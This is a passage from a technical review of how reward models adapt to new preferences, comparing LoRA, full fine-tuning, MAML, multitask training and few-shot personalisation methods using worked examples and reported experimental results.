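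How much the new preferences differ from the old ones probably matters more than the number of pairs. If the new raters only care more about brevity, a low-rank correction should be enough, because the backbone already represents length. A new language or a technical subject may need changes in many more directions, as the results on programming and maths suggest. In the encoder experiment at conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on familiar prompts and by 5.8 on artificial attempts to get around safety rules. Tuning may shrink that gap too, but it is a reason to test on the new kind of input as well as the old.

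Zhang and colleagues found that low-rank adapters did not work well for first turning a language model into a reward model, which seems an especially large change, until the team had updated the whole backbone once. Yet the Google reward models also started from language models, and their adapters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how thoroughly each team tuned its adapters.

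For a first attempt with LoRA, the evidence favours adapters on all the weight matrices, a modest rank such as 8 or 16, small batches, and a search over learning rates around ten times those for full fine-tuning. At rank 16, the two common rules for α (a fixed value of 32, or twice the rank) give the same number. If compute allows only one setting to be varied, it should be the learning rate. If LoRA still trails after that, a few repeated runs with different seeds will show whether the gap is real before the developer commits to full fine-tuning.

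## How does meta-learning a reward function build on fine-tuning, and does it beat it?

LoRA limits how fine-tuning can change a reward model, while meta-learning usually keeps fine-tuning the same and uses earlier tasks to prepare a better starting point. In experiments on robots and on languages, this usually worked much better than training only on a few new comparisons. But a meta-learned model is also trained on a lot of extra data, and ordinary joint training on that data sometimes helps nearly as much.

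### Fine-tuning inside a second loop

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, describe it as training a model to be easy to fine-tune. For reward models, a task is one source of comparisons, such as a person, a language or a goal for a robot. Training repeats four steps:

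1. Pick a few tasks and draw two separate batches of preference pairs from each.
2. For each task, copy the shared parameters θ and take one or a few ordinary fine-tuning steps on the first batch, using the Bradley–Terry loss. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on that task's second batch.
4. Change θ so that the losses in step 3 would fall, and throw the adapted copies away. This is the outer loop.

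With a single inner step, MAML looks for the θ that minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i, α is the inner learning rate, and the sum runs over the tasks. The separate batches ensure that θ gets credit only for fine-tuning that carries over to new pairs, not for memorising the first batch.

When a new task arrives, the developer fine-tunes the model from θ. If both the inner and outer loops update every parameter, MAML is full fine-tuning from a specially prepared starting point. The main comparison is then between MAML and other ways of preparing that starting point.

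Multitask training is the closest alternative to meta-learning. If α is zero, the inner step leaves θ unchanged and the objective becomes Σ Lᵢ(θ), the joint loss over all tasks. Comparing meta-learning with multitask training therefore shows what the inner loop adds.

Other methods called meta-learning work differently. Cai and colleagues keep both loops, but their inner loop changes only a few weights per user. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, Jia (2024) trains a policy in the inner loop and uses the outer loop to improve one reward model shared by all tasks. On a new task, Jia trains only the policy, which requires example answers but no new comparisons.

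### A two-task example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two tasks with losses

L₁ = ½θ² and L₂ = 2(θ − 1)².

The best value is 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The loss for task 2 is four times as steep, so one fine-tuning step at a learning rate of 0.2 covers 80% of the distance to the best value on task 2, compared with 20% on task 1.

Multitask training minimises L₁ + L₂ before any adaptation. The slope of this sum is θ + 4(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.8. After one gradient step, the losses are 0.32θ² and 0.08(θ − 1)². MAML minimises their sum, which is lowest at θ = 0.2.

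| Starting point | Summed loss before fine-tuning | Task 1 after one step | Task 2 after one step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask, θ = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| MAML, θ = 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

MAML starts near the best value for the slow task, because fine-tuning can quickly reach the best value for the fast task even from far away. Before fine-tuning, MAML's starting point is about three times worse than the multitask one, but after one step it is about three times better. Testing a MAML model without adapting it would therefore be misleading.

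MAML's advantage also depends on stopping early. After ten steps, the summed loss is 0.004 from the multitask start and 0.0002 from the MAML start, and both are negligible. With real reward models, unlike in this example, long training on a few labels also fits the noise in those labels. A start that needs only a few steps avoids some of this overfitting.

### The first-order shortcut

To improve θ, the outer loop has to work out how a change in θ would affect each adapted copy. For one inner step, the gradient for task i is

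(I − α∇²Lᵢ(θ)) ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′),

where θᵢ′ is the adapted copy, I is the identity matrix and ∇²Lᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. Software can compute the product without storing this matrix, but Finn and colleagues note that it takes an extra backward pass.

First-order MAML leaves out the bracketed term and applies the ordinary gradient, computed at the adapted copy, to θ. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) explains that this avoids the heavy computation and memory use of full MAML but introduces a bias that cannot be eliminated.

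In the two-task example, the bracket equals 0.8 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2. Without the bracket, θ settles at 0.5, and the summed loss after one step is 0.10, about half the loss from the multitask start but more than the 0.064 of full MAML. The shortcut may hurt performance less in real networks. *Learning to Demodulate from Few Pilots via Offline and Online Meta-Learning* (2019) cites a report that it performs almost as well as full MAML in networks with ReLU units, a common type.

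Reptile is even simpler. It moves θ part of the way towards each adapted copy. With one inner step, this is the same as multitask training. With two, θ settles at about 0.73 in the example. *Investigating Meta-Learning Algorithms for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2019) also likens Reptile to joint training, but *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that Reptile can end up far from the joint-training solution when it takes several inner steps.

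### When the inner loop should help

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked out when MAML beats multitask training for linear models with squared error. They call a task hard if gradient descent makes slow progress on it. In their two-task model, the two methods choose the same starting point if the tasks are equally hard. MAML has a large advantage only when some tasks are much harder than others, the best solutions for the hard tasks are close together, and those solutions are far from the ones for the easy tasks.

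With enough labels, the error after adapting from the multitask start is about 1 + R²/r times the error from the MAML start, where R is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy solutions and r is the variance of the hard solutions. For R = 3 and r = 1, the ratio is 10. For R = 1 and r = 4, it is 1.25, which might not justify the extra work of MAML.

A preference that depends on small details would probably count as hard for a reward model, since Xie and colleagues found that pairs with similar vectors produce small updates. So MAML might help with a group of code reviewers who all care about subtle bugs, if most of the other tasks involve more obvious differences.

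The theory requires many labels per task, which is awkward for a method meant for scarce data. If the hard task is a quarter as steep as the easy one, as in the example above, the number of labels per task must be much larger than about seven times the number of dimensions. Even 50 effective dimensions would require far more than 350 labels. With fewer, noise in the inner step reduces MAML's advantage.

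Collins and colleagues also tested their ideas on image classification. Their hard tasks had 20 classes with one labelled example per class, and their easy tasks had two classes with ten examples per class. When half of the training tasks were hard, MAML reached 17.9% accuracy on new hard tasks, compared with 8.6% for training without the inner loop. When only 1% were hard, MAML reached 11.8%, compared with 8.2%. Developers who use MAML may therefore want to sample hard tasks more often than they occur naturally.

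Other evidence on the inner loop is mixed. Finn and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning, MAML was a much better starting point than ordinary pretraining. Collins and colleagues cite several image classification studies in which removing the inner loop reduced performance little or not at all.

The inner loop probably also contributes more when no single model could satisfy every task at once. A single reward model can learn French and Indonesian preferences without conflict, because the language is clear from the prompt. But if two people disagree about the same pair, or a robot must reach a goal that isn't in its reward function's input, joint training can only find a compromise.

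### Robots that learn from fewer comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to meta-train reward functions for simulated robot arms. Each reward function was a small network that scored each moment of behaviour. To compare two short clips, they added up each clip's scores and applied the Bradley–Terry model to the totals. All the parameters could change in both MAML's inner and outer loops, so adapting to a new task was full fine-tuning, though of a network thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

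They meta-trained on ten tasks and tested on six new ones, such as closing a window and opening a drawer. They mainly compared the method with PEBBLE, which learns a reward function for each task without data from earlier tasks. They allowed between 200 and 2,500 comparisons per new task, a twentieth of the maximum PEBBLE's developers had used. The MAML version solved almost all the tasks nearly every time, and on all but one it eventually matched a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few comparisons and needed about 20 times as many to match the MAML version.

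This was possible because Hejna and Sadigh labelled the comparisons for the ten earlier tasks automatically, using the known rewards. They used 25 variations of each task and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in all. The method saved about 93,000 comparisons over the six new tasks. At that rate, if people had supplied the earlier labels, it would have taken almost 100 new tasks for the method to reduce labelling overall. Fewer earlier labels might have been enough, but they did not report how performance depended on the number of labels.

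They collected comparisons in small batches while the policy was learning. After each batch, they reset the reward function to its meta-learned starting weights and adapted it to all the comparisons gathered so far. They tested the reset against a baseline called "Init", which began with the same meta-learned weights but continued from the end of the previous training round. Init usually did better than PEBBLE but worse than the version with resets. This makes sense because MAML prepares the model to adapt in a few steps from its starting weights, and a model that has already fitted early comparisons has moved away from them.

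Resetting mattered less when the task was to make a simulated cheetah run at a given speed. Init did almost as well there, and both versions needed only about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE fell well short even with 1,000. Init also used a different optimiser for adaptation, so the reset may not explain the whole difference on the arm tasks.

Init also starts from the MAML weights, so it doesn't show what the inner loop contributes. Hejna and Sadigh did not include a reward function pretrained with multitask training. Their results strongly support using data from earlier tasks, but some or all of the saving might have been possible without the inner loop.

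Small human trials gave encouraging results. One experienced user trained policies for four tasks, giving between 36 and 100 comparisons for each. The comparisons took from about 22 minutes to an hour per task, while the user trained four policies side by side. PEBBLE never learned to close a window from this feedback, but it made some progress at closing a door, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough. The meta-learned reward function encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, and the researchers cite door closing as a case where pretraining constrained the reward function too much.

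Four users also trained a simulated arm to reach a target, using 48 comparisons per policy. The MAML version beat PEBBLE for all four, but its performance declined for users whose answers matched the true reward less than about 75% of the time. Judgments about text may often be noisier than this. Two raters who are each independently right 75% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

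Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to do better than adaptation on a task very different from the earlier ones. They did not test this, but the argument about starting points supports it. If the earlier tasks all reward one kind of behaviour, a few gradient steps may not be enough to undo the model's preference for it.

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts to a new task without fine-tuning. It trains a network to predict preferences from a short list of numbers describing the task. For a new task, it draws many candidate lists and keeps the one whose predictions contradict the fewest of the user's answers. This limits the harm from a few wrong answers, but the method can only choose among the kinds of task it learned to represent in training.

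### Theory for new languages

The most direct test on language models is the multilingual study by Lin and colleagues, which uses MAML in two ways. MAML-RLHF prepares a reward model, which then trains a policy. MAML-DPO prepares the policy itself, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Their main theorem for reward models says that training finds a point close to the ideal MAML starting point. The expected distance between them is at most 2ασ/m, where σ measures how much the gradients differ between languages and m measures how sharply the MAML loss curves. The proof assumes that

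- the score is a weighted sum of fixed features
- the comparisons in every language vary in every feature direction
- the gradients do not differ too much between languages.

The theorem assumes fixed features, so it applies to a reward head on a frozen backbone, not to full fine-tuning or to the LoRA adapters used in the experiments. It also assumes that each outer step averages over 1/α² randomly drawn languages, where α is the inner learning rate. For the larger reward model, α is 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would require more than 100 million languages per step, but the experiments usually trained on four. A similar theorem for DPO also assumes a limit on how strongly the original policy favours one response over the other.

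Two further results, both for DPO, compare how quickly models adapt from different starting points. The researchers conclude that training on other languages gives an advantage over training only on the target language, and that this advantage does not depend on α. The inner loop has an additional effect relative to multitask training, which shrinks in proportion to α and can be positive or negative, depending on where the best solutions for the different languages lie.

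The theory therefore predicts that most of the gain comes from the other languages' data. But it compares guarantees about how many steps each method needs, and a method with a better guarantee isn't always faster in practice. It also measures the quality of a starting point by its average squared distance from the tasks' best solutions. In the two-task example, that distance is 0.34 for both θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2, even though MAML's starting point has less than a third of the other's loss after one step. So the theory could leave out much of the inner loop's effect.

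### Results with 100 comparisons

Lin and colleagues measured how often the trained policy beat the untrained policy on 1,000 prompts, as scored by the judge reward models described earlier. The table gives the MAML-RLHF results for a 270-million-parameter policy and 100 comparisons in the target language. All the methods adapted LoRA matrices in the reward model. The last two columns split MAML's lead over target-only training into the part that multitask training also achieved and the part that the inner loop added.

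| Target language | Target only | Multitask | MAML | Points from other languages' data | Points from the inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 15 | 2 |
| Catalan | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 13 | 0 |
| Romanian | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 3 | 22 |
| Arabic | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 | 9 | 18 |
| Slovak | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 | −1 | 2 |
| Indonesian | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 | −5 | 38 |

MAML beat target-only training by 19 points on average, and the inner loop contributed 13 to 14 of those points. The inner loop added at most two points in French, Catalan and Slovak, but 18 or more in Arabic, Romanian and Indonesian. The Arabic result is uncertain because the standard errors for MAML and multitask training were each over six points. Variation between the three repeated runs is far too small to explain the Romanian and Indonesian differences.

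MAML-DPO showed a similar pattern with the same small policy. With 100 comparisons, it beat multitask training by less than one point in French and Catalan, but by 8 to 21 points in Arabic, Slovak, Indonesian, Malayalam and Kannada. With the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the gains were slightly larger in French (1.4 points) and Catalan (2.3) but much smaller in Romanian (4.6, compared with about 20 for the small policy).

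Language similarity does not fully explain when multitask training is enough. French, Catalan and Romanian are all Romance languages, like those in the main meta-training set, but Romanian does not follow the same pattern as the other two. Lin and colleagues also prepared the larger model on different sets of languages and adapted it to French. Distant languages such as Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as Romance ones. That test had only one target language, but it suggests that much of what transfers is not specific to a language family.

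### Results with thousands of comparisons

The next table gives average DPO win rates over French, Catalan and Romanian as the amount of target data grows.

| Policy | Target comparisons | Target only | Multitask | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 72.4 |
| 270 million parameters | 4,000 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| 270 million parameters | 40,000 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
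| 7.1 billion parameters | 100 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| 7.1 billion parameters | 8,000 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| 7.1 billion parameters | 40,000 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 69.0 |

With 40,000 comparisons, multitask training beat MAML on the larger policy in all three languages, by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit of meta-training to fade once the target data outnumbered the meta-training data. That could explain why MAML's lead over target-only training shrank on this model, but not why multitask training kept a larger lead, or why MAML's lead over multitask training grew on the small model.

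Some baselines also got worse with more data. For the small policy in French, target-only DPO scored 53.8% with 100 comparisons, 56.2% with 4,000 and 54.0% with 40,000. Target-only RLHF fell from 69.3% with 12,000 French comparisons to 64.9% with 40,000. More data from the same source should not normally make a policy worse, so chance or poor settings probably affected these runs. The tables for larger datasets don't report variation across repeated runs, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

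The appendix gives the corresponding reward model results for the small policy, again averaged here over the three Romance languages:

| Target comparisons | Target only | Multitask | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 71.6 |
| 12,000 | 65.2 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 77.0 |

Data from other languages account for 57% of MAML's lead with 100 comparisons, 77% with 12,000 and 87% with 40,000. The inner loop's contribution falls from 7.9 points to 1.1, as expected if MAML's starting point matters less during longer fine-tuning. In French, multitask training beat MAML with both 12,000 and 40,000 comparisons.

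For the 7.1-billion-parameter model, MAML-RLHF beat target-only training by 9.5 to 16.4 points with 8,000 comparisons. Without a multitask baseline, we can't tell how much of that gain came from meta-learning and how much came from training on data from other tasks.

### How much of the gain comes from the inner loop?

The win rates may overstate how much MAML helps the reward model, because Lin and colleagues also used MAML in an earlier stage of the MAML-RLHF pipeline, where the policy learns to imitate example answers. The policy therefore had its own head start from other languages.

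After adapting to only 100 French comparisons, the MAML pipeline had a win rate of 66.2%, slightly above the 64.9% for target-only training on 40,000. The pattern was the same for Catalan and Romanian. The target-only reward model was trained on almost as much target data as the judge, so it should predict the judge's choices well. MAML's higher win rate therefore probably comes at least partly from the policy's training.

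The choice of opponent may add to the effect. In one of the researchers' Romanian examples, the small untrained policy ignores the language of the prompt and answers in English. If it often does this, a trained policy could win many comparisons just by answering in the right language. That is useful to learn, but it isn't the same as learning what Romanian speakers prefer.

Pairwise accuracy measures the reward model more directly. Lin and colleagues plotted it for Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, and report that MAML was consistently more accurate than target-only training as the models adapted to 100 comparisons. In Slovak, though, the resulting policies' win rates were within about a point of each other, so a more accurate reward model did not lead to a clearly better policy. Lin and colleagues do not discuss how MAML's accuracy compared with that of multitask training, which would isolate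 the effect of the inner loop.

There is therefore reason to be cautious about the 38-point gain in Indonesian. Multitask training did worse there than using no other languages, which could mean that joint training was harmful or that its settings were poor. A large benefit from the inner loop is also somewhat surprising, because in theory the inner loop makes only a small correction when α is small. The benefit may still be real, but a gain in pairwise accuracy over a well-tuned multitask baseline would be better evidence.

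A convincing test would also use the same policy training for every method.

The evidence is strongest for using data from other tasks, which helped in most of the method comparisons and which the theory also predicts will help. The inner loop's contribution ranges from slightly negative to very large. It tends to be greater when the target task has few preference comparisons, and multitask training can outperform MAML when there are many.

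Neither Hejna and Sadigh nor Lin and colleagues show whether MAML beats multitask training when every parameter of a large reward model is trained. Memory would not be the main obstacle to testing this. By the earlier arithmetic, fully fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB before activations, and first-order MAML would add about 16 GB for a temporary adapted copy.

Trying both methods with LoRA takes little compute. On one Nvidia H200 chip, Lin and colleagues prepared the 7.1-billion-parameter reward model in 8 hours with multitask training and 10 hours with first-order MAML, and adapted it to 100 comparisons in 15 minutes. A developer with comparisons from several related groups could begin with multitask training, which has no inner learning rate to tune. They could then leave one group out, adapt the model to a few of its comparisons, and measure accuracy on the rest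 to see whether the inner loop is worth adding.

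## What works when one person gives only a handful of comparisons?

Four comparisons can come out in only 16 ways, so they can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's N choices as an N-bit description of that person. A few bits are too little to teach a reward model a new taste, but they may be enough to identify one it has already learned from other people, and the methods in this section all rely on that.

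Methods that adapt a reward model to one person from a handful of comparisons can work well on artificial users whose tastes researchers designed to conflict. On these users, the best method beats a pooled reward model by about 25 points. On real people, the gain is often about one point and sometimes zero. The larger gains in some papers seem to come from comparisons with poorly trained pooled models.

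### Weighting shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train several reward functions that all users share, and give each user personal weights over them. The score of a response for user u is

r_u = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a shared function and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The method has three steps:

1. A frozen reward model turns each response into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a small trainable matrix turns the vector into one score per shared function.
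2. Training adjusts the matrix and the weights of all the training users together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each user's weighted score.
3. When an unseen user arrives, the developer keeps the matrix fixed and fits only that person's weights to the new comparisons.

Nobody decides in advance what the functions should measure, but suppose one turns out to reward brevity and the other detail. An unseen user picks a short answer that leads by 2 on brevity and trails by 1 on detail. With a weight of w on brevity and 1 − w on detail, the margin is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. The loss keeps falling as w rises, so the best fit is w = 1, and after one comparison the model scores this person's answers on brevity alone. If the user next picks an answer that leads by 2 on detail and trails by 1 on brevity, w drops to 0.5, so a couple of labels can change the result a lot even when there is only one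 number to fit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of this problem. Fitting each person's weights separately ignores other people's weights, and a single best estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. In the paper's method, a trained encoder turns each comparison into a rough estimate of the person's taste with a margin of error. The method then averages these estimates, giving more influence to the more certain ones, and derives the person's weights from how close the result is to each of several shared taste profiles. This takes one forward pass, with no fitting for each person.

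Their training loss also shrinks a pair's margin when the shared functions disagree about it. In the example with equal weights, the two functions give margins of 2 and −1, which average 0.5. The correction divides this average by about 1.37, which lowers the predicted probability of the choice from 0.62 to 0.59. They report higher accuracy than LoRe on three datasets. Unlike Bose and colleagues, they fully fine-tuned the shared functions' 0.6-billion-parameter backbone. Full fine-tuning on everyone's data can therefore be combined with very small changes for each person.

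### Learning where the weights should start

Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, keeps the weighted sum but replaces the separate fit with one gradient step from shared starting weights w₀. It uses MAML's two loops. The inner loop takes this step, changing only the user's weights, and the outer loop adjusts both w₀ and the shared functions.

In the brevity example, suppose w₀ gives both functions a weight of 0.5. The first choice has a margin of 0.5, so its gradient is scaled by 0.38. One plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to 0.88 for brevity and 0.31 for detail. (In this method, the weights don't have to add up to 1.) Brevity now counts for more, but the model still gives detail some weight.

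Cai and colleagues use only two shared functions because they found that adding more made little difference. In the outer loop, they give more weight to users whose loss remains high after adaptation. They multiply a loss 0.5 above the batch's threshold by 0.73 and a loss 0.5 below it by 0.27.

They tested the method on two datasets of real people's choices. PRISM contains live conversations with language models, and after filtering it has 1,287 users with about six conversations each. The Reddit data contain judgments of summaries by 40 annotators, of whom the 20 unseen ones supplied 50 comparisons each, which is rather more than a handful. The table gives accuracy on unseen users:

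| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, earlier embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, later embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

With the earlier embeddings, which the baselines apparently also used, the gain over the pooled model is 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit. These gains are small, but they are averages over 20 random splits of the users, so they are probably not just luck.

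When the researchers removed meta-learning and fitted each user's weights separately, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%. This matches LoRe's score, as expected, because the two procedures are then nearly the same. A version that adapted one small network instead of weights over two functions scored 63.8%. Both versions scored below the pooled model, so adapting badly to a few labels was less accurate than not adapting at all.

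Accuracy averaged 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of unseen PRISM users, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was 36.1% without meta-learning and 37.2% without the extra influence for hard users. Chance alone could produce a similar number, though these users may have unusual tastes. If the model were right 65% of the time for every user, and each had ten test pairs, accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. To find out whether the model consistently serves some people badly, researchers would have to identify the users with low scores on one set of comparisons and test the model on another set from the same users.

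It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalisation. Cai and colleagues report that the inner loop takes one Adam step, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so each of a user's two weights would change by about 0.001. Such a change could reorder two responses only if they were nearly tied or if the two functions produced very large scores that almost cancelled. The outer loop could in principle train the functions to produce such scores. Accuracy did rise as unseen users supplied more comparisons, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. But the ablations omit a simple check, which is to score unseen users with the starting weights and no adaptation step.

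### Reweighting heads by their mistakes

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe) doesn't need data that record which person made each choice. Lee, Williams and colleagues attach 100 small heads to one backbone and train them all on the same ordinary preference dataset. The researchers add the output of a different fixed random network to each head to keep the heads from becoming identical. All the heads fit the training data, but their predictions differ where those data don't determine the answer.

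For a new person or dataset, the developer counts how many of the few labelled pairs each head ranks wrongly and weights the head in proportion to e^(−errors). The final score is the weighted average of all the heads' scores. With five labels, a head that makes one mistake gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that makes three. If ten of the 100 heads make no mistakes and the other 90 make two each, the ten get 45% of the total weight. The heads add only 0.03% to the parameters of a two-billion-parameter model, and reweighting them takes no gradient steps.

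Counting mistakes limits the harm from a single bad label, because it ignores the size of each margin. If the weights depended on the Bradley–Terry loss instead, a head that contradicted one mislabelled pair by a margin of 6 would have its weight multiplied by 0.0025. On a dataset of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts, but only to 62.3% with a loss of this kind. With one label, the loss did slightly better (62.5% against 60.8%), probably because one right-or-wrong result barely distinguishes the heads.

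The next table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, with the labels drawn separately for each of the benchmark's component datasets:

| Model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best possible weights, found with the test labels | 93.1 | 97.2 |

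With one label, the smaller model did worse than before. It needed five labels to match the original reward model and ten to beat it by 1.3 points. The last row shows that much better weightings of the same heads exist, so the limiting factor on this benchmark is finding them from so few labels.

HyRe also beat putting the labelled examples in a language model's prompt, but the comparison is tilted in its favour because it was already ahead without any labels. On the refusal questions, HyRe scored 58.6% with no labels and 71.3% with ten, while a prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.6% and 63.4%. The ten examples therefore narrowed HyRe's lead. Prompting was far less reliable, however, and the Llama model's accuracy dropped to 41.2% with 20 examples.

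RewardBench mostly tests whether a model recognises the better answer to a type of request, not whether it can learn one person's taste. In either case, HyRe works only if some of its heads already rank pairs in the desired way. That condition evidently failed on the four WILDS datasets mentioned earlier, which include satellite photographs and wildlife images. The shift there is in the inputs, not in anyone's preferences. A developer extending a reward model to a new language or technical subject could face the same problem. HyRe is better suited to disagreements over tone or length.

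### Reading examples from the input

An in-context reward model takes the person's earlier comparisons as text, each consisting of a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The response to be scored comes after them. The model's weights don't change for a new user. Training on many users is supposed to teach the model to infer a person's preferences from the examples and apply them.

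Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that small models trained this way generalize poorly to new prompts. On a dataset with two types of artificial user, adding four examples to the input raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48.4% to 97.1%, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53.3%. The researchers suspect that the model relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, rather than learning the users' preferences.

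They then reversed the labels on some of the examples, swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They kept only the reversals for which every artificial user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other target response. A model that used the examples correctly should therefore have changed its prediction every time. Across two backbones and three datasets, the in-context models changed an average of only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels raised the rate from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

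Their alternative, P-TTT, writes the examples into the network by a fixed formula. In some layers, it treats one weight matrix W as adjustable, and updates it once for each comparison:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the vectors that reach this matrix at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, η sets the step size, and v is a direction that the model computes from its reward head's weights. For a new response with vector k, the matrix's output shifts along v in proportion to (k⁺ − k⁻)·k. The score therefore rises if the new response resembles the chosen example more than the rejected one.

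For example, suppose the chosen example has the vector (1, 0) and the rejected one has (0, 1). A new response at (0.8, 0.3) gains 0.5, up to a constant, and another at (0.2, 0.9) loses 0.7, so the margin between them shifts by 1.2 in favor of the first. Reversing the label exactly reverses this shift, at least in the one-layer model for which this is proved. The prediction changes if the shift is larger than the model's margin without any examples. In the experiments, P-TTT changed 78% of its correct predictions when the labels were reversed.

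All the comparisons push along the same direction v, so together they amount to a rank-1 adapter like those in the section on LoRA. But a formula sets this adapter's values without a backward pass, which is why scoring was six to ten times as fast as with per-user fine-tuning.

The next table gives accuracy with four comparisons per user and the 0.5-billion-parameter backbone:

| Artificial users | Pooled model | Examples in the input | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
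|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 49.9 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Four types | 58.4 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8 | 51.1 | 58.2 | 61.3 |

With a one-billion-parameter backbone, P-TTT again ranked first and the pooled model was far behind on two of the three datasets. The formula matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced it with one designed for predicting the next word, accuracy on the two-type dataset fell to 50.1%.

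### What choices alone reveal

In-context models may be unable to adapt to unseen people from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that this adaptation is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer, which averages the labelled differences between responses and applies a fixed linear transformation to the result.

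But choice rates level off as a preference gets stronger. Suppose a person values accuracy at 4 and brevity at 1, and compares pairs of answers that differ by one unit in one of these qualities. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will pick the more accurate answer 98% of the time and the briefer one 73% of the time. Subtracting the share of choices that go the other way gives averages of 0.96 and 0.46. The person cares four times as much about accuracy as about brevity, but the ratio of the averages is only 2.1. If one answer is one unit more accurate and the other is three units briefer, the person would favour the first by 4 − 3 = 1, but a model that uses the ratio of 2.1 would favour the second.

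No single linear transformation can undo this distortion for everybody. But the choices still contain the missing information, because a rate of 98% implies a margin of about 4. Ordinary logistic regression would recover that margin from enough comparisons if the features are known. The theorem therefore shows a limit of one way of using the examples. It also applies to unlimited data, whereas with four comparisons nobody could tell a rate of 98% from one of 90%.

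Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each decision takes, since people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice (with +1 for one response and −1 for the other) divided by twice the average time equals the margin. They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, holding out some participants as a new group. The table gives the accuracy of a small language model, GPT-2, on that group:

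| Choices per person in the input | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

Response times helped when a person made four choices, but helped much more with 16. They may be harder to use for chatbot answers, because the time a person takes depends heavily on how much there is to read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably.

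### Why the gains shrink on real people

The artificial users in these tests differ from real people in ways that make personalisation easier. In the two-type dataset, one type of user always picks the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always picks the one rated higher for honesty. The prompts differ between training and testing, but the two types are the same, so the model only has to work out which type each user is.

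PersonalLLM has more variety. Each simulated user picks whichever response scores higher under that user's weighted combination of ten existing reward models. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling both assume that people's preferences resemble such a combination, which is nearly true by construction on PersonalLLM but may not be true of real people.

How researchers pick the response pairs also matters. Bose and colleagues took the responses that each user scored highest and lowest out of eight, and most people can agree that a very good answer beats a very bad one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues probably used pairs that divide the users, given that their pooled model scored no better than chance. The results differ accordingly:

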